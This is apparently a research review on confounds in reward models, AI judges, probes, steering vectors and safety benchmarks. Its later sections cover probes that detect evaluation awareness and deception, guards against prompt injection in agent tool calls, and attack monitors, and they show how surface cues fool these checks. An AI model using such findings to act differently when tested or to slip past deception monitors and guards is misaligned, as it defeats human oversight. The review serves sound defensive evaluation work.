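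By contrast, the reward models generalised too widely from length and compliance with the request. They predicted that an unseen response would win because it was longer or more compliant, and memorised the exceptions. In PRISM, many of the most memorised pairs had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. Features of flattery and agreement mattered little overall, except for unquestioning acceptance of the user's framing.

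These results are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair has only five held-out runs. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are another reason to prefer group holdouts to random splits. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out source models or user groups.

### AI judges

Auditors can test AI judges with the same kind of edits. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark of 12 biases from human-labelled pairs and applied it to 11 judges and seven reward models. For most of the biases, a language model removed a feature from the better response and added it to the worse one, and a stronger model discarded pairs in which the better response no longer seemed better. Their measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

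BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the edit and wrongly after) / (pairs judged correctly before)

The average rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a judge trained specifically for evaluation. The edits were single rewrites, however, and the rate counts only changes from right to wrong. Zhou and colleagues also report the changes in the other direction:

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy before | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
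|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-7B | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the edits clearly pushed judgments in one direction. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the two kinds of change nearly cancel out, and the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. Much of its 11.4% BSR probably reflects pairs that were nearly tied. Accuracy alone would not have identified the more vulnerable models. AllenAI's reward model was as accurate as Skywork's before the edits, but its BSR was twice as high, at 23.3%.

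Among the reward models, attractive formatting reversed 20% to 50% of correct judgments, length 13% to 38%, and false appeals to authority only 4% to 12%. Statements of gender or race reversed 15% to 55%, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as discriminatory associations. They added a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better response. A reward model might instead have lowered the response's score because the sentence is irrelevant and, coming from an AI system, false. Adding an equally irrelevant sentence about something else would separate the two explanations.

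*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five general-purpose models as judges on pairs for which the right verdict was a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the version with the tested feature minus the share for the other version. Markdown formatting had the largest effect, with scores from 0.68 to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. When the versions differed in length, Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models preferred the longer one, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, at −0.12. All five usually chose the longer response when the shorter one had been cut off, so none of them penalized length in every case.

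The two studies differ on how much the order of presentation affects judges. Soumik found almost no effect, with scores of at most 0.04. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, putting the worse response first reversed 8% to 53% of correct judgments. The difference in method explains at least some of this gap. Soumik showed each judge two identical responses and allowed a tie, which is an easy case to recognise. Zhou and colleagues used responses that differed, so an unsure judge may fall back on the order. Their result is more relevant to real comparisons, though it also includes some random changes of verdict. The judges in both studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

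### Which confounds distort reward models most

The studies use different units, so a single ranking would be misleading. It is more useful to compare separately how many models have a bias, how large it is and how well it responds to correction. In the last column, "linear correction" means removing a direction from the reward model's activations.

| Confound | How common | Size | Response to correction |
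|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | All five models tested | 9 to 31 points of accuracy | Linear correction nearly removes it |
| Formatting | Most models tested | Bold preferred in up to 99% of pairs | Deleting examples isn't enough |
| Length | Nearly all, but in both directions | From −25 to +34 points of accuracy | Linear correction works well, retraining had no clear effect |
| Wrong answers from users | All five models tested | 24% to 63% of answers | Linear correction also reduces useful agreement |
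| Vagueness and jargon | Four models with the same training data | Disagreement with people on over half of pairs | Retraining helps |
| Position in a list of options | All five models tested | Under 1 to 28 points | Linear correction works for some models |
| Style of a language model | All five models tested | Correlation of about 0.1, at most 0.4 | Resists linear correction |

Formatting and length biases are the most widely documented. Among biases in recent reward models that have a clear standard of correctness, the largest is the penalty for hedging, which makes the models choose wrong answers over right ones. Deference to a user's mistake is probably the most serious bias overall. It is common and large, and it is hard to remove because a reward model needs some willingness to agree with users who are right. Sensitivity to a model's style is equally hard to remove but seems smaller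 on average.

Length is the most disputed feature, because even the same reward model can give opposite results. AllenAI's reward model lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution to a mathematics problem was verbose. But in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, lengthening the worse response and shortening the better one reversed 38% of the same model's correct judgments, in favour of the longer response. The model may treat length differently in mathematics and in ordinary conversation. Shortening may also have removed useful content from the better responses. Either way, a single length coefficient for a reward model can be wrong for much of what the model scores.

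Another reason the evidence on formatting conflicts is that people's preferences vary between tests. In the comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred structured answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as the reward models did. In Soumik's much smaller check, two people judging 30 pairs chose Markdown over plain text with the same content only 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A strong preference for formatting would count as good calibration in the first test and as a bias in the second. An auditor therefore needs judgments on the same kind of prompts and edits from the people whose preferences the reward model is supposed to represent.

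## Checking datasets for probes and steering vectors

The two sets of examples used to build a probe or steering vector often have much less in common than the two responses in a preference pair, which at least answer the same prompt. Researchers may use different instructions, sources or layouts to produce each set, and any unintended difference between the sets can affect the resulting probe or vector. The sets can also be very small. One published probe uses a single pair, the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?"

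### How an unbalanced feature enters the direction

Suppose that a text's activation is a sum of contributions. Showing the concept adds a vector u, and having some other feature adds a vector w. If a share p₊ of the examples with the concept have the feature, and a share p₋ of those without it, subtracting the two averages gives

v = u + (p₊ − p₋)w

as long as everything else is balanced. The feature drops out only if it is equally common in both sets.

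A modest difference in how often a confound appears can affect a probe's score more than deception does. Suppose 60% of the deceptive examples and 40% of the honest ones mention money, so v = u + 0.2w. Suppose also that u has length 1 and that w is perpendicular to it and three times as long. When a difference-of-means probe projects a new text's activations onto v, deception adds 1 to the score, up to a constant scale, and a mention of money adds 0.2 × 3² = 1.8. An honest text that mentions money would then score higher than a deceptive text that doesn't.

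A logistic regression probe can do better because it can give little weight to a feature that often predicts the wrong label. But if the feature and the label coincide in every training example, no fitting method can separate them.

High accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to detect a concept, such as "horse", in an image classifier. They then collected horse-free images that the probe wrongly accepted and trained a second probe with those images as its only positive examples. Across 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Things that accompany a concept, such as fields and fences, could therefore account for up to 24 of the ordinary probes' 31 percentage points above chance.

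### Crossing the concept with the confound

To separate a concept from a confound, the researcher collects examples of all four combinations and gives each the same weight. If μ(concept, confound) is the average activation in one of these four cells, the direction is

v = ½[μ(yes, yes) − μ(no, yes)] + ½[μ(yes, no) − μ(no, no)]

Each bracket compares examples with the same confound value, so w cancels. A probe trained on only the two cells where concept and confound coincide can also be tested on the other two, where its errors show whether it learned the concept or the confound.

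Devbunova, in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this 2×2 design to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The usual training data, benchmark questions and casual chat messages, fills only two of the four cells. Devbunova added the other two:

| Format | Evaluation | Deployment (ordinary use) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
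| Casual | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | Users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

Length was another possible shortcut, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew a matching number of ShareGPT messages from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each set.

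The rewriting introduced another artifact, because DeepSeek-V3, the language model that rewrote the ShareGPT messages, sometimes added an answer, for example in a field marked "Answer:". The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these leaks and 94% to 95% afterwards, probably because real benchmark questions don't come with answers. Without the cleanup, the audit would have underestimated how strongly the probe relied on format.

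The table shows the share of prompts classified as evaluation at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The results at other layers were similar.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the benchmark format rather than the style of the language. Rewriting the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone without that format had almost no effect.

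Training on the crossed data removed this shortcut, but it is less clear that the new probe recognises evaluation. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, yet the probe classified every MuTual line as evaluation. It may have learned to recognise MuTual instead. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT messages. The training and test prompts came from the same sources, so this test can't show whether the probe recognises evaluation or just MuTual. A group holdout with a new source of casual test questions could. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, which is another reason for doubt. Devbunova describes some of the data as approximations, and tested only one model and only linear probes.

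*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same four sets to test whether open models can themselves tell evaluation from deployment. It measured this by AUC, the probability that a random evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a random deployment prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AUC fell from 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.491 on the crossed data, no better than guessing, and the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. This supports the view that much of the apparent ability depends on format. However, the MuTual lines may explain some of the failures, since people might not recognise them as test questions either.

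### How much the wording of the prompts matters

Even with the format under control, a researcher still has to choose how to tell a model that it is being tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured the effect of this choice. He wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and wrapped all 36 combinations around identical task text. For each combination he computed a difference-of-means direction and tested it on 400 other prompts. The score, which follows the practice of earlier studies, is the largest value over all layers of

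|AUC − 0.5|

Some researchers have used such scores to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. For four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the answer depended on the framing. Three examples used the same evaluation framing but different framings for ordinary use, and their correlations between score and model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 combinations of framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within the range of these correlations.

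Correlations over four models can easily arise by chance, so Noël recomputed each trend on separate halves of the test prompts. The two halves agreed closely (reliability 0.874), so the trend is repeatable for a given framing, but it changes with the framing. The directions also change with the framing. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), whereas directions from different framings had an average similarity of 0.37.

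Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Only 0.8% came from differences between models that held across framings. Most of the rest came from interactions, in which a framing raised the score of one model and lowered that of another. Such interactions limit how reliably the scores can rank models:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance between models, F is the variance from interactions between model and framing, I is the variance from interactions between model and test prompts, and R is the remaining variance. The number of framings is k, and the number of blocks of test prompts is n. F was 13.4 times as large as I. With the usual single framing, reliability was 0.018. Adding test prompts without limit would raise it only to 0.021, while adding framings without limit would raise it to 0.541.

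A common target for reliability is 0.80, which these four models could never reach. If models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough. Noël's own measurements on a second family of models, OLMo-2, gave ten. A stricter calculation, which treats the two kinds of framing as separate choices, requires 56 evaluation framings. These numbers are rough, because they come from few models and depend on how varied Noël made his framings. Still, a comparison between models clearly needs many framings, and researchers should report the score for each one.

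Details that papers often omit also made a large difference. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that differed in choices such as which tokens to average and how to encode line breaks. All 12 were consistent with the published descriptions. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

### Control tasks and text-only baselines

A probe's score means little without a comparison. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on such a task only by memorising the labels. They train the same kind of probe on the real task and on the control task, and report

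selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 92% on the real task and 88% on the control task has a selectivity of only 4 points, so its accuracy may come more from its capacity to memorise than from what the activations represent.

Control tasks don't detect confounds. Their random labels have no connection with topic, so a probe that only recognises topics would do badly on the control task and well on a real task in which topic predicts the label, giving it high selectivity.

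Noël adapted the idea to difference-of-means directions, which have little capacity to memorise. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of example i, the control direction is

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The random signs destroy any consistent difference between evaluation and deployment but leave the prompts, layers and scoring as they were. Noël applied this control to the data that one of the published studies had released for four models, using two ways of formatting the prompts. The control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. With one kind of formatting, only one model's published score exceeded the control by two standard deviations. With the other, the scores of two different models did, so no model passed with both. Even a meaningless direction gets a positive score here, because the score takes the best of many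 layers and ignores the sign.

Test prompts need a separate audit. A classifier based only on how often each word appeared could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts among Noël's 400 test prompts with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone. Words such as "choice" indicated evaluation prompts, and words such as "write" indicated deployment prompts.

The best evidence that evaluation awareness survives changes of wording comes from the same set of prompts. Nayan and colleagues rewrote the prompts, which lowered one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet a probe trained on the originals still reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on the rewrites. They conclude that the model's internal representation survived. But word counts easily separate the original prompts, so the probe may instead rely on differences in wording or subject that the rewrites kept. Training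 a word-count classifier on the originals and testing it on the rewrites would show whether such differences are enough to classify the rewrites.

Nayan and colleagues also added an evaluation direction to several layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random vectors had no comparable effect. Random vectors are a weak control, and a vector built from the difference between benchmark and casual format would have been more informative.

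Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found that their own contrast between good and bad reasoning was largely a contrast between finished and unfinished solutions. They looked for internal features of Llama-3.1-8B that separated solutions that had earned high rewards during training from those that had earned low ones. The features they selected did separate the two sets, but a classifier that saw only the text reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Three crude cues (length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer) gave about 0.70, though that estimate is imprecise. Of the good solutions, 99% contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

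### What deception probes respond to

Researchers usually obtain deceptive answers by asking models for them, so the label is closely linked to the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examines this link using 8,916 answers to factual yes-or-no questions. Three models answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When each answer is paired with its original system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation), the prompt predicts the label perfectly. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's system prompt, so that a probe could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart.

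They built three more tests, each of which reverses a correlation that is common in training data:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely one.
- Persona belief: the system prompt describes a character who privately believes the falsehood but may or may not express it.
- Compliance: the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

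The table shows results for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a true answer as more truthful than a false one, so a value near 0 means the probe consistently scores false answers as more truthful.

| Training data of the probe | Original system prompts | Same system prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
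| Role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including answers that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fourth probe shows why removing one confound isn't enough. The system prompt couldn't predict the label in the probe's training data, and the probe's score hardly changed when both answers followed the same system prompt. But it did worst on the compliance test. The false replies in its training data contradicted information in the system prompt, so the probe may have learned to detect conflicts with the prompt instead of false statements.

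The last probe is the researchers' own. Its training data includes questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so the true answer sometimes follows the instructions and sometimes breaks them. This is the same principle as the 2×2 design. The probe's perfect compliance score is unsurprising because its training examples targeted that confound. The 0.976 is better evidence because the training data included no examples of such characters.

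All eight earlier probes failed at least one test, but a probe can pass the three extra tests and still be confounded. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's system prompt, so some other confound must be responsible.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes on examples that are false or sound deceptive but involve no attempt to deceive. The examples included sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", a medieval peasant with limited knowledge, and lines that the model was told to recite or translate. Both probes, one trained on contrasting instructions and the other on role-play stories, often classified these examples as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues recommend such negative controls for any probe meant to detect an intention to deceive.

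The two studies define deception differently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* labels a medieval physician's false statements as lies because they contradict what the ordinary assistant would say. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false statements as honest. A probe can't satisfy both definitions. The first suits a monitor meant to protect users from false information, and the second suits one meant to detect bad intentions. Whether role-play is a confound or part of the target depends on which definition the researcher chooses.

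### High-stakes probes

Some probes have done well in tests for confounds. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote their training texts in pairs, one with high stakes and one with low stakes, and had instructions to keep the two as similar as possible. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately varied four features that might otherwise have become confounds:

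- language: English, French, German or Hindi
- length: from about 20 to about 200 words
- tone: casual, polite, angry or vulnerable
- style: for example, a question, a third-person statement or a prompt to a language model

They then trained a probe on texts with one value of a feature and tested it on texts with another, for example training on English and testing on Hindi. None of the four features had a significant effect on accuracy. The probes also reached an average AUC above 0.91 on six datasets from other sources, much better than a classifier based on word frequencies. This is good evidence that a contrastive dataset can produce a probe that doesn't depend on the features its makers varied.

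The probe's known errors involve features that McKenzie and colleagues hadn't varied systematically. GPT-4o had relied heavily on certain words to convey high or low stakes, and a word-count classifier predicted 88.9% of the training labels even though they had filtered out texts with the most revealing words. The probe classified a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's score for a serious situation.

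GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets, so the probe could gain accuracy by matching GPT-4o's particular standard for what is serious. McKenzie and colleagues checked a sample of the labels by hand and agreed with about 87% of them, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

### Topic and label confounds in steering vectors

A confound in a steering vector affects what the model writes, and balancing the examples may not fully prevent this. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested vectors for 40 kinds of behaviour on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They randomised the answer letters and, where relevant, "Yes" and "No", but a vector often still worked better when the target answer was in one position or was one of the two words. The position or word that worked better varied between datasets. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on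 almost half the inputs.

The formula for v shows why balancing couldn't prevent this. Balancing removes the letter A's average contribution to the vector, but the model may still respond more strongly to the vector when the answer is A. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for each position and answer word. Later work has studied what happens when the examples are unbalanced, and how to detect or correct it.

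Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted a topic confound. For ten concepts, they sorted examples into five topic clusters and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single cluster. They built each steering vector by subtracting the average activation over all classes of examples from the average for the target concept. An AI judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The combined score was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed data. The skewed vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it mostly represented the topic.

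Their remedy keeps only the directions in which the target examples vary more than the others. It computes

A = S(target) − r × average of S(other classes)

where S describes how far the activations in a class spread from the common centre in each direction, and r sets the penalty for variation in other classes. The method then projects the steering vector onto the directions where A is largest. With the skewed data this gave a score of 0.543, compared with 0.583 for removing the known topic direction. It recovered about 86% of the gap between the uncorrected vector and that ideal correction without using any topic labels. The similarity to the topic direction fell to 0.071.

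The projection works because the other classes also vary by topic. It cannot detect a confound that occurs only in the target examples. If only the target examples had bullet points, A would be large in the direction that represents bullet points, and the method would keep that direction as part of the concept.

Another kind of confound arises when researchers build a vector from a model's correct and incorrect answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on deciding whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly every entailment right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. Its average activation on right answers minus its average on wrong answers was therefore much the same as its average on entailment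 examples minus its average on contradiction examples.

Steering with this vector evidently made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" without improving its reasoning. Accuracy on contradictions rose from 0% to 100%, but when Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector to 500 entailment examples, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, as the model gave 298 new answers of "contradiction". Adding the vector only at the final answer produced the full effect, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had none. On three other reasoning tests, directly raising the output score of the desired label gave the same accuracy as steering.

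The size of the collapse may depend on the steering strength, which was 1.5. The paper states that no strength corrects the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but this is hard to reconcile with its table of different strengths, which lists 100% accuracy on the original test between 0.25 and 1.0.

Yuan and Vlachos suggest including equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each label. That would normally break the link between label and correctness, but it was impossible here because the model had no correct answers for contradictions. They also suggest swapping the labels in the examples, or removing the part of the vector that directly favours one label. A simple test for any method is to apply the vector to related tasks that the model already does well and check that its accuracy doesn't fall.

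### A checklist for building a contrastive dataset

1. Define the concept, including the awkward cases. For deception, decide in advance how to label role-play, sarcasm, recitation and honest mistakes.
2. List everything that may differ between the two sets because of how they came about. Besides length, topic, source and layout, consider the system prompt, the answer word, how likely the model finds the text, and whether the text obeys the instructions.
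3. Cross the one or two most dangerous features with the concept and fill every cell. Crossing five two-valued features with the concept would take 64 cells, so match or randomise the rest.
4. Match lengths across all cells, bin by bin, and do it after any rewriting.
5. Search the rewritten examples for leaked answers and for stock phrases of the model that wrote them.
6. Train a classifier on word counts alone, for both the training and the test examples. If it separates the classes almost perfectly, a high probe score is weak evidence about the model's internal representation.
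7. Write several framings for each side of the contrast and report the result for every one. To compare models, start with about ten.
8. Keep whole sources, templates and characters out of training, and test on them.
9. Add negative controls that share the surface features but lack the concept, and compare the probe with directions built from randomised labels.
10. For a steering vector, report results by answer position and answer word, test it on tasks that the model already does well, and compare it with directly raising the output score of the desired answer.

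## Checking safety evaluations

Confounds can enter a safety evaluation through the test items, the scoring of individual answers or the total score. Test items can contain cues that give away their labels. An automated judge can respond to an answer's fluency or tone instead of its safety. Even when the individual verdicts are accurate, the total score can mostly reflect something other than safety, such as the models' general ability. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others, so each needs its own check.

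### Cues in the test items

Demirkiran and Ernstberger audited two datasets of recorded tool calls by AI agents. Both are part of TS-Bench, a collection for testing guards that judge each step before the agent carries it out. AgentDojo-Traj comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email. It has 1,220 steps in four domains, and 352 of them are unsafe. AgentHarm-Traj comes from tests of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and 525 of its 731 steps are unsafe.

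The check on AgentDojo-Traj uses a lookup table of tool names. The table records whether each tool's steps in the training data are mostly safe or mostly unsafe, and every later step with that tool gets the same label. Tools that don't appear in the training data get its most common label. The table doesn't use the user's request, the tool's arguments or anything the agent has read, so it can't determine whether an action is authorised.

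They scored it with F1, a common measure for guards:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe steps the rule flags, FP the number of safe steps it flags, and FN the number of unsafe steps it misses. A perfect score is 1. The lookup table scored 0.901 when the test steps came from new interactions in the same domains. A high score is expected here because 40 of the 51 tools occur with only one label. When the test steps came from a domain left out of training, the score fell to 0.495.

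Most of the fall occurred because only 211 of the 1,220 steps use a tool that also occurs in another domain. The table had no entry for the tools in the other 1,009 steps, so it labelled them all safe and missed 209 unsafe ones. It also did badly on the 211 steps with familiar tools, flagging 137 of the 143 unsafe steps but also 64 of the 68 safe ones. The table's entry for a tool, based on one domain, was therefore nearly useless in another.

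A guard trained on all four domains could therefore score about 0.9 on a random split by memorising tool names, and only a domain holdout would reveal this. The audit doesn't show that any guard does this, and AgentHarm-Traj contains some evidence against it. In 16 groups of steps with identical tools and arguments but labels that differ by task, TS-Guard, a guard built for this kind of data, gave an average risk score of 0.922 in the unsafe contexts and 0.413 in the safe ones. It must have used something besides the action, although that could be another cue in the context.

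The audit also covered LinuxArena, a set of recorded agent sessions on live software systems. The public sample repeats some sessions, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the duplicates, which left 576. Ranking these by average command length, with shorter commands treated as more suspicious, separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.910. They then checked whether a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 was merely reproducing this ranking. Among sessions with commands of roughly similar length, the monitor's scores still had an AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length, so the monitor was using other information.

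### Constant answers and the unit of evaluation

Calling every step in AgentHarm-Traj unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836. The formula gives no credit for clearing a safe step, so a rule that never clears one can still score well when most steps are unsafe. If a share π of the items is unsafe, the score for always answering "unsafe" is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

and π is 0.718 here. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It averages the share of unsafe steps that a guard flags and the share of safe steps that it clears, so a constant answer always gets 0.5.

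*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether recorded agent interactions are unsafe. Its items are 52.7% unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 97% of the safe records as safe, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702. Anyone who reports F1 should therefore also report the F1 of the constant answer.

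F1 also depends on whether each step or each interaction counts as one item. In AgentHarm-Traj, harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and harmless ones 1.65, so counting steps gives the harmful ones far more weight. The table compares the two ways of counting. The shares and the constant answer's score for interactions follow from the dataset's 72 harmful and 125 harmless interactions.

| Equal weight for each | Share unsafe | F1 of always "unsafe" | F1 of TS-Guard | Balanced accuracy of TS-Guard |
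|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 72% | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.754 |
| Interaction | 37% | 0.535 | 0.719 | 0.776 |

TS-Guard's F1 falls by 0.183, but the constant answer's F1 falls even further, so TS-Guard's lead over it grows from 0.066 to 0.184. TS-Guard's balanced accuracy also rises slightly. The fall in its F1 therefore mostly reflects the smaller share of unsafe items. Steps are the right unit for a claim about how many individual decisions a guard gets right, and interactions are the right unit for a claim about how many tasks it handles correctly.

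Neither unit shows how often a failure would occur in real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. They suggest weighting the results by how common each kind of request is:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

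Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hate prompts. In a collection of real conversations, these topics made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. Multiplying each topic's share of requests by its non-refusal rate gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 90,000 requests and one unrefused hate request per 15,000, a sixfold difference. These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, and they do not account for how much harm each failure does.

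### A paired test with repeated calls and a placebo

In AgentDojo-Traj, a tag surrounds the text that an attacker has injected. All the unsafe steps have this tag in their history, and so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how often seven guards blocked safe steps with and without the tag. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that they prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74.5% of the tagged steps and 0.4% of the others. That is a gap of 74 percentage points, while the gaps for the other six guards ranged from 3.6 to 10.5 points.

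They therefore chose Haiku for a paired test. They selected 64 tagged steps, eight safe and eight unsafe from each domain, and fixed this selection before running any guard on edited versions, so they couldn't favour steps that gave striking results. They prepared five versions of each step:

- the original
- one with a reworded tag, which called the enclosed text untrusted external content instead of information
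- one with a meaningless code in place of each tool's name, but the same description and arguments
- one with both edits
- a placebo edit, which changed only the line breaks and indentation of the record

Haiku judged each version three times, making 960 calls in total. Repeated calls are necessary because a hosted model can give different verdicts on identical inputs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also mixed the versions together in random order. If they had run all the originals first, a change in the provider's service during the experiment could have looked like an effect of the edits.

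As with any paired edit of a guard's input, they measured the average change in the probability of blocking. If Haiku blocks a step in all three calls with the original input and in one of three with the edited version, that step contributes −2/3 to the average. An auditor who only counted changed verdicts could mistake random variation for an effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which they tested in the same way, changed its verdict in about 6% to 7% of comparisons between single calls, whether or not the input had changed. These changes went in both directions about equally often, so the average largely cancels them out.

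| Edit | Change for Haiku 4.5 (points) | 95% range | Change for GPT-5.6 Luna (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the tag | −8.33 | −15.05 to −2.49 | 0.00 |
| Renaming the tools | +11.46 | +2.69 to +20.59 | +1.04 |
| Placebo | −1.56 | −6.78 to +2.78 | +1.04 |

Subtracting the placebo effect leaves −6.77 points for the tag and +13.02 for the tools, and both ranges still exclude zero. With both edits together, the change was −2.60 points and not statistically clear, as expected if the two effects partly cancel.

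Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every call, so the edits changed only how often it raised false alarms. Its accuracy was 73.4% on the originals, 81.8% with the reworded tag and 62.0% with the renamed tools. Presenting the same actions differently therefore moved Haiku's score by up to 20 points, enough to change its rank among guards.

The evidence comes from few steps, however. The reworded tag led to 16 fewer blocks in 192 calls, all from six safe steps. The result is also weak evidence about other guards, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger picked Haiku for its unusually large gap. Changing the tag hardly affected Luna's decisions, and it changed three of 64 decisions by a deterministic version of TS-Guard.

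### Why the 74-point gap overstated the effect

The 74-point gap was measured on safe steps only, but half of the steps behind the 8.33-point change were unsafe ones that Haiku always blocked. On safe steps alone, the change was 16.67 points, which is the fairer comparison and still less than a quarter of the gap.

The gap is so large because tagged and untagged steps differ in their requests, histories and arguments as well as in the tag. Tagged steps also come from interactions in which somebody has injected instructions, so a cautious guard might block them even without the tag. Luna, for example, had a gap of 10.5 points but no average response to the reworded tag.

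Still, the 16.67 points don't measure the tag's whole influence. The edit replaced one tag with another, so any effect of having a tag at all would remain. Removing the tag would test for that effect, but it would also remove legitimate evidence of where the text came from.

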